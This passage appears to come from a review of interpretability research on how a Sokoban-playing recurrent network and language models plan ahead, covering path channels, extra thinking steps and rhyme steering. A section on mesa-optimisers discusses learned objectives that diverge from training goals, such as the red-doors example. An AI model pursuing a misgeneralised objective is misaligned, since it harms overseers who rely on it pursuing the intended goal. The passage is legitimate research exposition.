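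The map also works on boards of other sizes. The DRC's output stage accepts only 10 × 10 boards (counting the border), but its three layers can process a grid of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage with probes that read the next action from the third layer, and combined the probes' outputs across the grid. Without further training of the three layers, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, some with more than four boxes. These successes, though few, show that the planning does not depend entirely on the size of the training boards.

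### Networks without memory, and another game

Both research groups also examined ResNets, which have no memory and must work out everything again at each step. This makes them closer to Leela, which also chooses each move in a single pass.

The ResNet of Bush and colleagues has 24 blocks of layers. Their one-square probes improved until about layer 10 for box directions and about layer 16 for agent directions, so the network may compute the boxes' routes before the agent's path. The ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for their DRC. A probe that read all the ResNet's layers together had an F1 score of 84.5 for box directions, close to the DRC's 86.4, and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. No single layer gave a score above 63.9, so different layers may hold different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve from one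 step of the game to the next, as expected for a network without memory.

The studies agree that a ResNet represents future box moves and builds up this representation layer by layer. The evidence that the network uses the representation comes from Bush and colleagues' interventions, as the 2024 paper's ResNet appendix reports only probe results. The interventions worked very well at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan early and then refines it, which would make the plan easiest to change at the first layer.

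The evidence from other games is thinner. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC learned faster and scored higher than ResNets in MiniPacman, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, but they compared only scores. Taufeeque and colleagues confined their 2024 study to Sokoban. Bush and colleagues probed a DRC(3,3) that they had trained on a version of MiniPacman, and at first found little sign of the agent approach direction. When they limited the probes to predicting the next 16 steps, one-square probes could read which squares the agent would visit, but the direction of travel was much easier to read from a 3 × 3 patch.

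A shorter horizon makes sense in a game where moving ghosts can quickly spoil a long route. The decoded paths often led to a nearby power pill, which lets the agent eat ghosts for a while, or to a ghost the agent could already eat. Large parts of these paths changed as the game went on. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary and suspect that their labels only approximate what the network represents. They ran no interventions in this game, so it is unknown whether the network uses these paths to choose its moves.

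## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and chooses a plan

Probes show that a DRC stores a map of future pushes and acts on it, but they don't show how the network computes the map. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a DRC(3,3) to find out. In their account, routes grow from both the boxes and the targets, shrink back when they run into walls, and suppress each other where they compete for the same square.

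### Path channels

The network's hidden state consists of the outputs of its three layers. Each layer outputs 32 numbers for each square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so it resembles a greyscale picture of the level. The network has 96 channels in total.

A path channel's activity on a square marks the direction in which a box or the agent will leave that square. In a "box right" channel, a strong value on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 path channels. The other 37 channels include some that mark objects, such as the targets, and some with no clear meaning.

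Each direction has several channels, partly because short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels cover the 40 after that. This lets the network plan two different pushes on the same square. Suppose one box will soon be pushed right across a square and another will later be pushed down across it. The short-term "right" channel is active and blocks the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the first box has passed, the short-term "down" channel is no longer blocked and the stored direction moves into it.

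The researchers labelled the channels by inspecting them, which could have led them to see what they hoped to see, so they checked the labels in several ways. In one check, they predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activity, compared with 21% for predictions from the current board alone. The channels therefore carry information about the future that the current board does not directly show.

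The researchers also tested the network after removing what the path channels had stored over time. At each step, they replaced the channels' values with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from an empty memory. On medium levels, doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by only 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. Most of the memory that matters is in the path channels, though the other channels also contribute.

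Finally, the researchers edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to see whether the agent would change course. Editing the box channels redirected it in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels in 53.2%. They note that the agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they did not limit the test to those moments. Both figures use the lenient best-case measure from the 2024 study, on which the probes had scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The channels clearly control the agent's path better than the probes did, but for boxes the margins of error overlap.

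The network's memory also works differently from what its design suggests. The forget gate sets how much of the cell state to keep, but replacing its values with their averages reduced performance by less than 3%. Doing the same to the cell state at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%, and doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The plan therefore survives mainly because the network rewrites it into the hidden state at every tick, which also lets it change the plan.

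### Growing a route from both ends

The small level below is an illustration, and all numbers used with it are invented. B is a box, T is its target, # is a wall and lowercase letters are floor. The agent can get behind the box through open floor above and to the left, which is not drawn.

```
B  a  b  x  #
c  #  d  #
e  f  T  #
y  #  #
#
```

The box can reach the target in four pushes, either by going right through a and b and then down through d, or by going down through c and e and then right through f. A box pushed onto x or y would be stuck.

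The network starts building routes from their ends, at the boxes and targets. Its encoder, which converts the picture of the board into inputs for the layers, contains filters that detect boxes and targets a few squares away. For a "right" channel, these filters activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. For a "down" channel, they activate squares below a box and squares above a target. In the illustration, the encoder gives the right arrow at B a value of 1.0 and the down arrow at d, just above the target, a value of 0.7.

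The layers then lengthen these fragments with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. A kernel is a small table of weights, here 3 × 3, that sets how much each neighbouring square contributes to a square's new value. Forward kernels copy an arrow to the next square in the same direction, working from the box towards the target, and backward kernels do this from the target towards the box. Turn kernels start an arrow in a different direction, but their weights are smaller, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it.

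These kernels amount to part of a transition model, which is knowledge of how a move changes the position. For example, a box pushed right ends up one square further right. The network learned this without anyone programming it in, because routes that obey the rules of the game led to more reward.

Suppose that each copy has 0.8 of the strength of the original, and ignore the turn kernels. The table follows the upper route.

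| Stage | → at B | → at a | → at b | → at x | ↓ at b | ↓ at d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder marks the ends | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The kernels extend both fragments | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| The wall beyond x adds −1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.49 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| The negative value travels back | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.49 | 0.56 | 0.7 |

After the extension, the fragments from the box and the target meet at b. But the forward fragment has also continued straight towards x, and at b the right arrow (0.64) is stronger than the down arrow (0.56). At this stage, the stronger arrow leads the box into the dead end.

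In the real network, a kernel can reach only one square in each direction. Routes grow faster because several layers have channels for the same direction, and each layer can add another square. On a 20 × 20 board, routes grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Erasing a dead end

The encoder and the channels that mark objects stop a route from extending into an obstacle or past its goal by adding negative values to the path channels at walls, at targets and next to boxes.

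The same negative values let the network back out of a dead end. Extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones. When a forward fragment hits a wall, its far end becomes negative, and the backward kernels carry this value towards the box. In the illustration, 80% of the −0.49 at x reaches b and lowers the right arrow there from 0.64 to 0.25. The down arrow at b is now stronger, so the route turns towards the target.

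Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20 × 20 level with a long false trail. A fragment growing backward from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values spread back along the fragment from the second wall, weakening it as far as the junction. The alternative branch then took over and eventually joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values around the final wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall instead of backtracking.

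To test how general this is, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when an arrow in the plan lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that would jam a box. This is plausible, but so far backtracking is well established only for the long-term part of the plan.

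### Choosing between two good routes

Pruning cannot decide between the two routes in the illustration, because both reach the target. The network chooses between them through what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Short-term path channels for different directions have negative connections to each other, so a strong arrow on a square weakens the other arrows there.

Suppose that small differences elsewhere on the board give the right arrow at B a value of 1.0 and the down arrow 0.9. Suppose also that each arrow's value in the next round is twice its current value minus the other arrow's, kept between 0 and 1. The right arrow stays at 1.0, while the down arrow falls to 0.8, then 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The initial difference of 0.1 is enough to eliminate the down arrow, and the agent pushes the box right.

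The real network behaved like this on a level with two equally good routes. One route started slightly stronger and shut off the other within two steps. When the researchers set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This ablation is good evidence that these connections cause the network to settle on one route, since cutting them removed the competition but left both routes intact.

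The long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If they did, the plan for one box could delete the plan for another box that has to cross the same square later.

The network must also turn the box's route into an action for the agent. It copies the box's arrows into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind a box to push it. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. Another group of channels picks out the arrow on the agent's square, and the network spreads that direction over the whole board, where the output stage reads it. Editing these last channels changed the action in about 99% of cases.

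### Levels larger than the training boards

Every kernel works the same way on every square, so the procedure should carry over to bigger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage with probes in 2024, and the modified network solved a 13 × 17 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

But its success rate fell as levels got larger. In the same collection, it solved 45% of levels that fit within the training size, 19% of those larger in one dimension and 13% of those larger in both. The probes are a weaker output stage than the original and chose the same action as it did in only 77.9% of cases on medium levels, so they, rather than the planning, may have caused some of the failures. Larger levels are also often harder for reasons other than distance.

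A zigzag corridor is a cleaner test because it is long but simple. The network solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much computation time it had. According to the 2025 paper, a route's activity fades as the route gets longer, and after about 10 to 15 squares too little remains to extend it. The training boards were small enough to solve without stronger kernels.

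If this explanation is right, strengthening the kernels should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, and it solved the level with the false trail at 40 × 40, up from 20 × 20. Such a simple change would probably not have helped if the researchers had misunderstood how the network extends routes.

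With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and activity on other squares changed chaotically. An invented example may explain why the range of useful factors is narrow. If each copy keeps 0.8 of the original's strength, a route has 11% of its strength left after ten squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises 0.8 to 0.96 and leaves 66%. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so activity grows with distance, and a mistaken route may become too strong for a wall to erase. The real network caps its values and is far more complicated, but it also has to preserve good routes while still being able to erase bad ones.

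### Whether the procedure is a search

Bush and colleagues had already inferred much of this procedure by watching the decoded plans change from tick to tick. Several routes seemed to grow from both ends at once, so they compared the process to a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. They took such revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans, but their evidence was a collection of examples that did not show what caused the revisions.

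The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues described similar revisions but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The researchers saw it give up one route for another, but did not find two routes present at the same time or any mechanism that compared their values. A probe trained to read the value of each plan failed. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. The number of positions A* had to explore did not predict how much extra thinking the network needed. The researchers acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different rule for what to explore.

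The 2025 paper removes part of the reason for this denial. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both at once, and one suppresses the other. The 2024 definition of search allows partial plans, so route fragments can count as candidates. It is still unclear whether the network evaluates the fragments' predicted outcomes and selects the best.

A route's strength partly reflects where it leads. A wall lowers it, and a connection to a fragment from the target raises it. The paper therefore treats the path channels as the counterpart of a value function, the part of a search that scores each option. Information about a bad end travels back to the start of the route, somewhat as minimax carries the result of a line of play back to its first move.

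But the strength of a route's activity is a poor measure of how good the complete route is. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13, and edited the hidden state at the start so that each route was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, because its last stretch was straighter and arrived with more activity. When they instead left the long route three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short one. The network takes whichever route connects first and, in a tie, the one that arrives with more activity. In normal play, it usually chooses the shorter route only because that route takes fewer ticks to grow.

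A procedure can still count as a search if it never compares the lengths of routes. Breadth-first search extends all routes one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. This finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, and computer scientists call it a search. The DRC's procedure is similar, but it grows routes from both ends and tends to extend them in straight lines. Unlike breadth-first search, it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route, or any route if the activity fades too soon.

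The more serious gap concerns whole plans. A computer can easily find a path for one box through a maze, but Sokoban is hard because the boxes get in each other's way and the order of pushes matters. The account of the weights explains pathfinding well but only partly explains how the network handles these difficulties. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network decides when to leave one box and continue with another, which it sometimes does to save steps. They also do not know why a small change to a wall or the agent's position can change the plan the network selects. Some channels they could not label seem to matter more on difficult levels.

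It is therefore reasonable to say that the DRC searches for routes for its boxes. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level, such as two different orders of pushing all four boxes, and chooses the better one. The studies disagree partly about the word "search", but whether the network compares complete solutions is a factual question that further work on the weights could answer.

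### The mesa-optimiser claim

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim in the 2025 paper that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced this term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser.

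The concept matters because the two objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach the door of a maze, with only red doors in training. The agent might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior would show which only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. An agent with the wrong objective could then competently seek out the red objects instead of the door.

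A system can behave well without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but only because a person designed it to. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had to illustrate the idea of a learned optimiser with TreeQN, a network whose designers built in a tree search, and suggested that another network might learn something similar. A network that learned to search from reward alone would be a real example.

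To qualify under the 2019 definition, the DRC needs a set of candidates, a process that selects among them and an explicitly represented objective that governs the selection. The path channels supply candidate routes, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects among them. Experiments on the weights and activations support both claims, so the DRC clearly has some of the structure the definition requires.

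The objective is the weakest part of the case. Taufeeque and colleagues identify it with the strength of the path channels, but the same activity also represents the plan, and no separate part of the network scores finished plans. Still, the network explicitly marks the targets and grows routes from them, so the goal of getting boxes there is arguably present in some form. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say more cautiously that they can identify "sort of a value function".

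A strict reading may also exclude too much. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as mesa-optimisers produced by evolution, but the brain presumably has no single place that stores an objective function and scores plans against it. If humans still qualify, a diffuse objective should not rule out the DRC. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimisation notoriously hard to define. The 2019 paper leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry Hubinger and colleagues.

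The slides define a mesa-optimiser more loosely, as any AI that optimises a goal and was itself produced by an optimiser. The DRC meets this definition more easily, but so do much simpler systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network that solves mazes by spreading negative values from dead ends until only the right path remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimisers. The DRC handles a harder game and several boxes, but its goals are hardly more varied.

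Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the DRC's objective differs harmlessly from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 per step, so shorter solutions earned more reward. The path channels do not account for length, as the choice of the 13-square route showed. This would be a small, real case of the mismatch in the red-doors example. On ordinary boards, the shortest route and the first to connect are nearly always the same, but editing the starting state made them differ.

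The network may instead have the right goal but an imperfect method. A person who takes the first good route they find on a map does not necessarily prefer long journeys. The researchers think that the network's estimate of future reward probably depends on how many squares are active in the path channels. If so, the estimate takes a plan's length into account, but the network does not use it to choose between routes. The experiment cannot show whether the network has a different objective or uses a shortcut that nearly always serves the original one.

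A more direct test would change the network's goal without changing how it plans. Researchers could move the internal marks for a target to an empty square and check whether the network builds, prunes and selects routes to that square as well as it does to real targets. If it did, that would show that the DRC has a goal separable from its habits of play, which is the part of the mesa-optimiser claim that most needs support.

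## What extra thinking steps do for the Sokoban network

The DRC extends its routes a few squares at a time and prunes dead ends only after reaching them, so it may have to act before its plan is ready. If so, more computation before its first move should improve its play. Researchers test this by holding the agent still at the start of a level. The network receives the same view again and updates its memory as usual, but the researchers ignore the action it chooses. They call each repetition a thinking step. In a DRC(3,3), a thinking step adds three ticks, where a tick is one pass through the three layers.

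### Levels gained and lost

Guez and colleagues introduced this test because they expected a planner to do better with more time. They gave five DRC networks up to ten thinking steps on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the networks solved about 5% more levels. A plain LSTM, whose memory has no grid shape, did not improve. To benefit from the extra time, a network therefore needs both memory and a learned procedure that makes progress when it runs repeatedly on the same input.

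In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7 percentage points with six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond 16. Their 2025 paper gives the same figure for ten repetitions, so the gain probably changes little between six and ten. The net figure combines gains and losses:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
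| Solved both times, with more reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with less reward | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

Without extra time, the network failed about 23% of these levels. Six thinking steps let it solve nearly 30% of those, but also made it fail about 3% of the levels it had been solving.

In one of the rescued levels, the network without extra thinking steps first pushed one box a square to the right. Then, while trying to deliver a second box, it blocked a third box's route to its target. With six thinking steps, it delivered the second box first and left room for the third. In another level, the extra steps made the solution slower because the network delivered a different box first and had to come back for the others.

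It is unclear why too many extra steps do harm. Long runs of identical views are presumably rare in training, so the network may have learned to build a plan without learning to preserve it indefinitely. Bush and colleagues saw something similar in levels from which they had removed the agent. The network still planned routes for the boxes, but in some levels it lost the whole plan after many steps.

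Extra thinking steps also had uneven effects on the modified DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues ran on levels of other sizes. In most collections of levels, two to four steps helped, but further steps did not. The network needed 128 steps to solve one level. It solved another with anything from 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

### How the plan changes

Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and used their probes to read its plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. The plan became more accurate over these ticks, for both the agent and the boxes and in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the plan for the boxes became more accurate, and that it grew longer, as measured by the unbroken chains of arrows that start at the boxes.

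"Accurate" here means that the plan matches what the agent later does. A network that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well, so these results show only that the plan settles. Solve rates are needed to show that it improves. Plan accuracy and solve rate do not always rise together. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9), which runs its single layer nine times per step. Its plan became more accurate during thinking steps, but it solved only 0.8% more medium levels. A DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs each once per step, solved 5.3% more. A network can therefore benefit from thinking steps even if it never repeats its layers within a step.

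Extra thinking steps help most in levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by how many thinking steps the DRC(3,3) needed to solve them, and levels that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average.

Extra thinking time also makes the network less greedy. Without it, the network fails some levels that it solves when given six thinking steps. In those failed attempts, it puts its first box on a target about four steps too early, which can block the other boxes.

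The corridor levels described earlier, where pushing the nearest box straight onto its target shuts the agent out, are built around this mistake. The network of Bush and colleagues failed all of them without help, but solved the vast majority when it had thinking steps. In a related set, the researchers varied the length of the corridor, with 80 levels for each length:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
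|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The decoded plans suggest why longer corridors take more time. At first, the agent plans to step towards the box and push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, the agent's planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes and the agent pushes the box out of the way.

This pattern also counts against the idea that extra steps help only because the network starts each level with an empty memory and needs a few steps to warm up before it plays normally. A warm-up should take about as long for a short corridor as for a long one.

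### Walking in circles

In ordinary play, nobody holds the agent still, and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has no action for standing still, since its four actions are all moves. Yet its agent sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels. They argue that the network has learned to make these loops because they give it time to improve its plan before a push that it cannot undo, even though every step brings a small penalty and delays the reward for finishing.

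Pacing delays the reward for finishing a level, and later rewards count for less. By a rough calculation, finishing in 30 steps is worth about 4.0 points at the start of the level, and six steps of pacing lower this to 3.3. Counting only this reward, the pause helps if it raises the chance of success by more than a fifth, for example from 50% to over 60%. Across all medium levels, six thinking steps raised the solve rate only from about 77% to 81%. A six-step pause in every level would therefore lose reward, so training should favour pacing only where the plan is still poor.

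The cycles fit this prediction. Most begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed. To separate the effect of pacing from that of timing, Taufeeque and colleagues compared each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle at the same point in another episode. On hard levels they found:

| Measure of the box plan | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
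| Gain in accuracy per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in length per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plan's accuracy improves 60% faster while the agent paces in cycles than at other times. The researchers take this as a sign that the network uses the cycles to plan, but the plan is also worse when a cycle starts, so it has more room to improve. Each step closes about 2.0% of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy during cycles and 1.9% outside them, so the network probably computes in much the same way whether or not the agent is pacing. The low starting accuracy is more informative because it shows that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor.

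Interventions give stronger evidence. When the researchers forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, they waited until the agent was about to walk in a loop and replaced the loop with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it had originally taken after the loop for at least 30 steps, so in those levels the loop seems to have contributed only thinking time.

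The researchers also retrained the network for 800 million steps with a fifth action, standing still. They tried penalties of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.1 points for it, compared with 0.1 for a move. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant, so it was replacing cycles with pauses.

If the loops were navigation mistakes, letting the network stand still at a lower penalty should not have removed them. Standing still brings the agent no closer to a box and reveals nothing new, because the whole board is already visible, so the remaining benefit is more computation. The comparison is imperfect because the solve rate ranged from about 70% to 60% across the versions. Some loops also remained, and the researchers accept that a small fraction of loops are probably accidents.

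They call most of the cycles deliberate, but the network may have no separate signal for "wait". A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31.0 out of 100, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. Some loops may arise when the agent's plan changes after it sets off and it turns back, as happened in the level with two equally good paths. Forced thinking would remove these loops too, because the plan would settle before the agent moved. In either case, the agent moves before its plan is ready, and training has not removed this habit because the extra time is often useful.

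### Planning on the way to the first box

The agent doesn't have to pace to gain time, because walking to the first box usually takes several harmless steps and the network can keep planning during them. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, examined how much a network relies on this. They trained networks similar to the DRC but with only one pass through the layers per step. Some carried their memory from one step to the next, while others started afresh at each step. They kept the computation per step about the same and varied how much of it went into additional layers.

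Networks with memory stopped improving at two to four layers. Those without memory needed more layers and still did worse, and with the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers. Anokhin and colleagues also used probes to compare the plans of a two-layer and a four-layer network, both with memory. At the start of a level, the four-layer network's plan included more of the agent's future moves. The two-layer network's plan caught up over the next few steps, and the two networks played almost equally well. The two-layer network seems to have taken several steps to do the planning that the four-layer network did at once.

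Leela can't be tested this way because it carries nothing over from one pass to the next, so showing it the same position again produces the same answer. It gets more computing time only if an outside program runs a search.

### When the benefit appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels became solvable with five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate plans gained more from the thinking steps. The ability to improve the plan during thinking steps appeared at about the same stage of training.

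This is expected if the benefit comes from the plan, but almost everything about a network improves early in training, so two abilities can improve together without one causing the other. The steering experiments are better evidence because, in the corridor levels, adding the right part of the plan directly to the network's activations had much the same effect as giving the network extra thinking steps.

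Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of eight thinking steps over none during a much longer training run of two billion steps. Most of the benefit had appeared by 70 million steps, less than 4% of the way through, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

The researchers speculate that the network became better at judging when to take time on medium levels, so forced thinking would add less. A simpler explanation is that forced thinking had fewer failures left to fix, since the network failed 52% of medium levels after 100 million steps but only 23% at the end of training. Both explanations may be true. If the first is right, the agent should have paced more selectively as training went on. Researchers could check this by counting cycles in saved copies of the network.

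### Whether the network uses the time to search

A search usually does better with more time, so the gains from thinking steps may suggest that the DRC searches. Taufeeque and colleagues tested one version of this idea with A*, a search algorithm that always explores next the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves still needed. For the estimate, they added up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions A* explores before finding a solution measures how hard the level is for this kind of search.

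If the DRC searched the way A* does, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* explores more positions. The researchers found only a weak correlation, among the levels that needed the most thinking.

The result is good evidence that the DRC does not work like A*, but weak evidence against other kinds of search. A* treats every arrangement of the agent and boxes as a separate position and explores them one at a time, while the DRC extends routes for several boxes at once. If a level allows many orders of pushes, A* may therefore have to explore a huge number of positions even when every route is short. A long corridor with few choices can be easy for A* but slow for a network that extends its routes a few squares at a time. A fairer comparison would count the rounds a parallel search from the boxes and targets needs, and check whether that count predicts how many thinking steps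 the network needs.

The corridor levels partly allow this comparison, and there the required time increased with distance. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network searches deeper when it has more time. The increase fits a search for routes, but it would also appear if the network extended a single plan and revised it when two parts conflicted. Neither the thinking steps nor the pacing shows that the network compares complete solutions.

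One training level suggests that the network sometimes fails to make such a comparison. The agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, then swaps them again, indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues liken this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic failure of planning programs that pursue their goals one at a time. They say such cases are rare and the network usually resolves conflicts between boxes. But in this level, even with plenty of time, it never settles on a plan that gives each box its own target.

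## How language models prepare a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The networks that play chess and Sokoban also choose one move at a time, but they represent some of their later moves. The equivalent for a language model would be choosing a later word before writing the words that lead up to it.

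A transformer can prepare a rhyme before writing the line because its attention heads can use the activations computed at every earlier token. Anything the model computed at the end of the previous line stays available while it writes the next. Training can encourage such preparation because it adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors on later tokens as well as on the next one.

Two early studies show why preparation is hard to demonstrate. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that the activations at a single token contain information about words two or more places ahead. But text is often predictable a few words ahead, and a model may pick up this information while it works on the next word. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether a model does extra work that helps only with later words, or whether its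 work on the next word is reused for later words. They trained models in which errors on later words could not adjust earlier computation. On ordinary text, the results mostly favoured reuse, although extra work for later words increased with model size.

Rhyme allows a clearer test of look-ahead because the last word of a rhyming line has to match a sound from the previous line, and the words just before it usually give little clue to that sound. Researchers also know in advance where the rhyme will fall, so they know which later word to look for.

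### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

A model could complete a couplet by improvising, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, when no rhyming word may fit. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

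The researchers traced how the model arrived at "rabbit" using a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers. It does this with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or an idea. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the word "rabbit". The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the substitute network rather than the original model and treats the attention patterns as fixed, so they used it to form hypotheses and tested these by changing features in the original model.

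The influences on the model's choice of "rabbit" were traced back to the line break after "grab it". Features on the token "it" activated features for words with a similar sound. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The candidate features then influenced other features, active just before the last word, that raised the probability of "rabbit".

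In one test, the researchers weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They repeated this at different tokens, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "green" feature is an ordinary feature that responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. Such a feature is part of a plan when it is active several words before the model writes the word.

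The target word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines without a comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred.

To test this beyond one couplet, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" injected, its line ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".

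Neither new line rhymes with "light", which means the injected word overrode the rhyme. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

The 70% measures how often the ending changed. The evidence about the words leading up to it is limited to examples, in which the rewritten lines do lead sensibly to their new endings. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. They also report that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the carrot couplet is a success case and may not be typical.

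### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can study models whose weights are public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They separately measured forward planning, in which an early representation determines the later rhyme, and backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading to the rhyme. In the carrot couplet, forward planning would make the line end in "rabbit", and backward planning would produce the earlier word "like".

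Their method needs no transcoder. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ake", and used 85 of them to calculate a steering vector. To turn an "-ight" rhyme into an "-ake" rhyme, the vector is

s = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ake" − average activations for "-ight")

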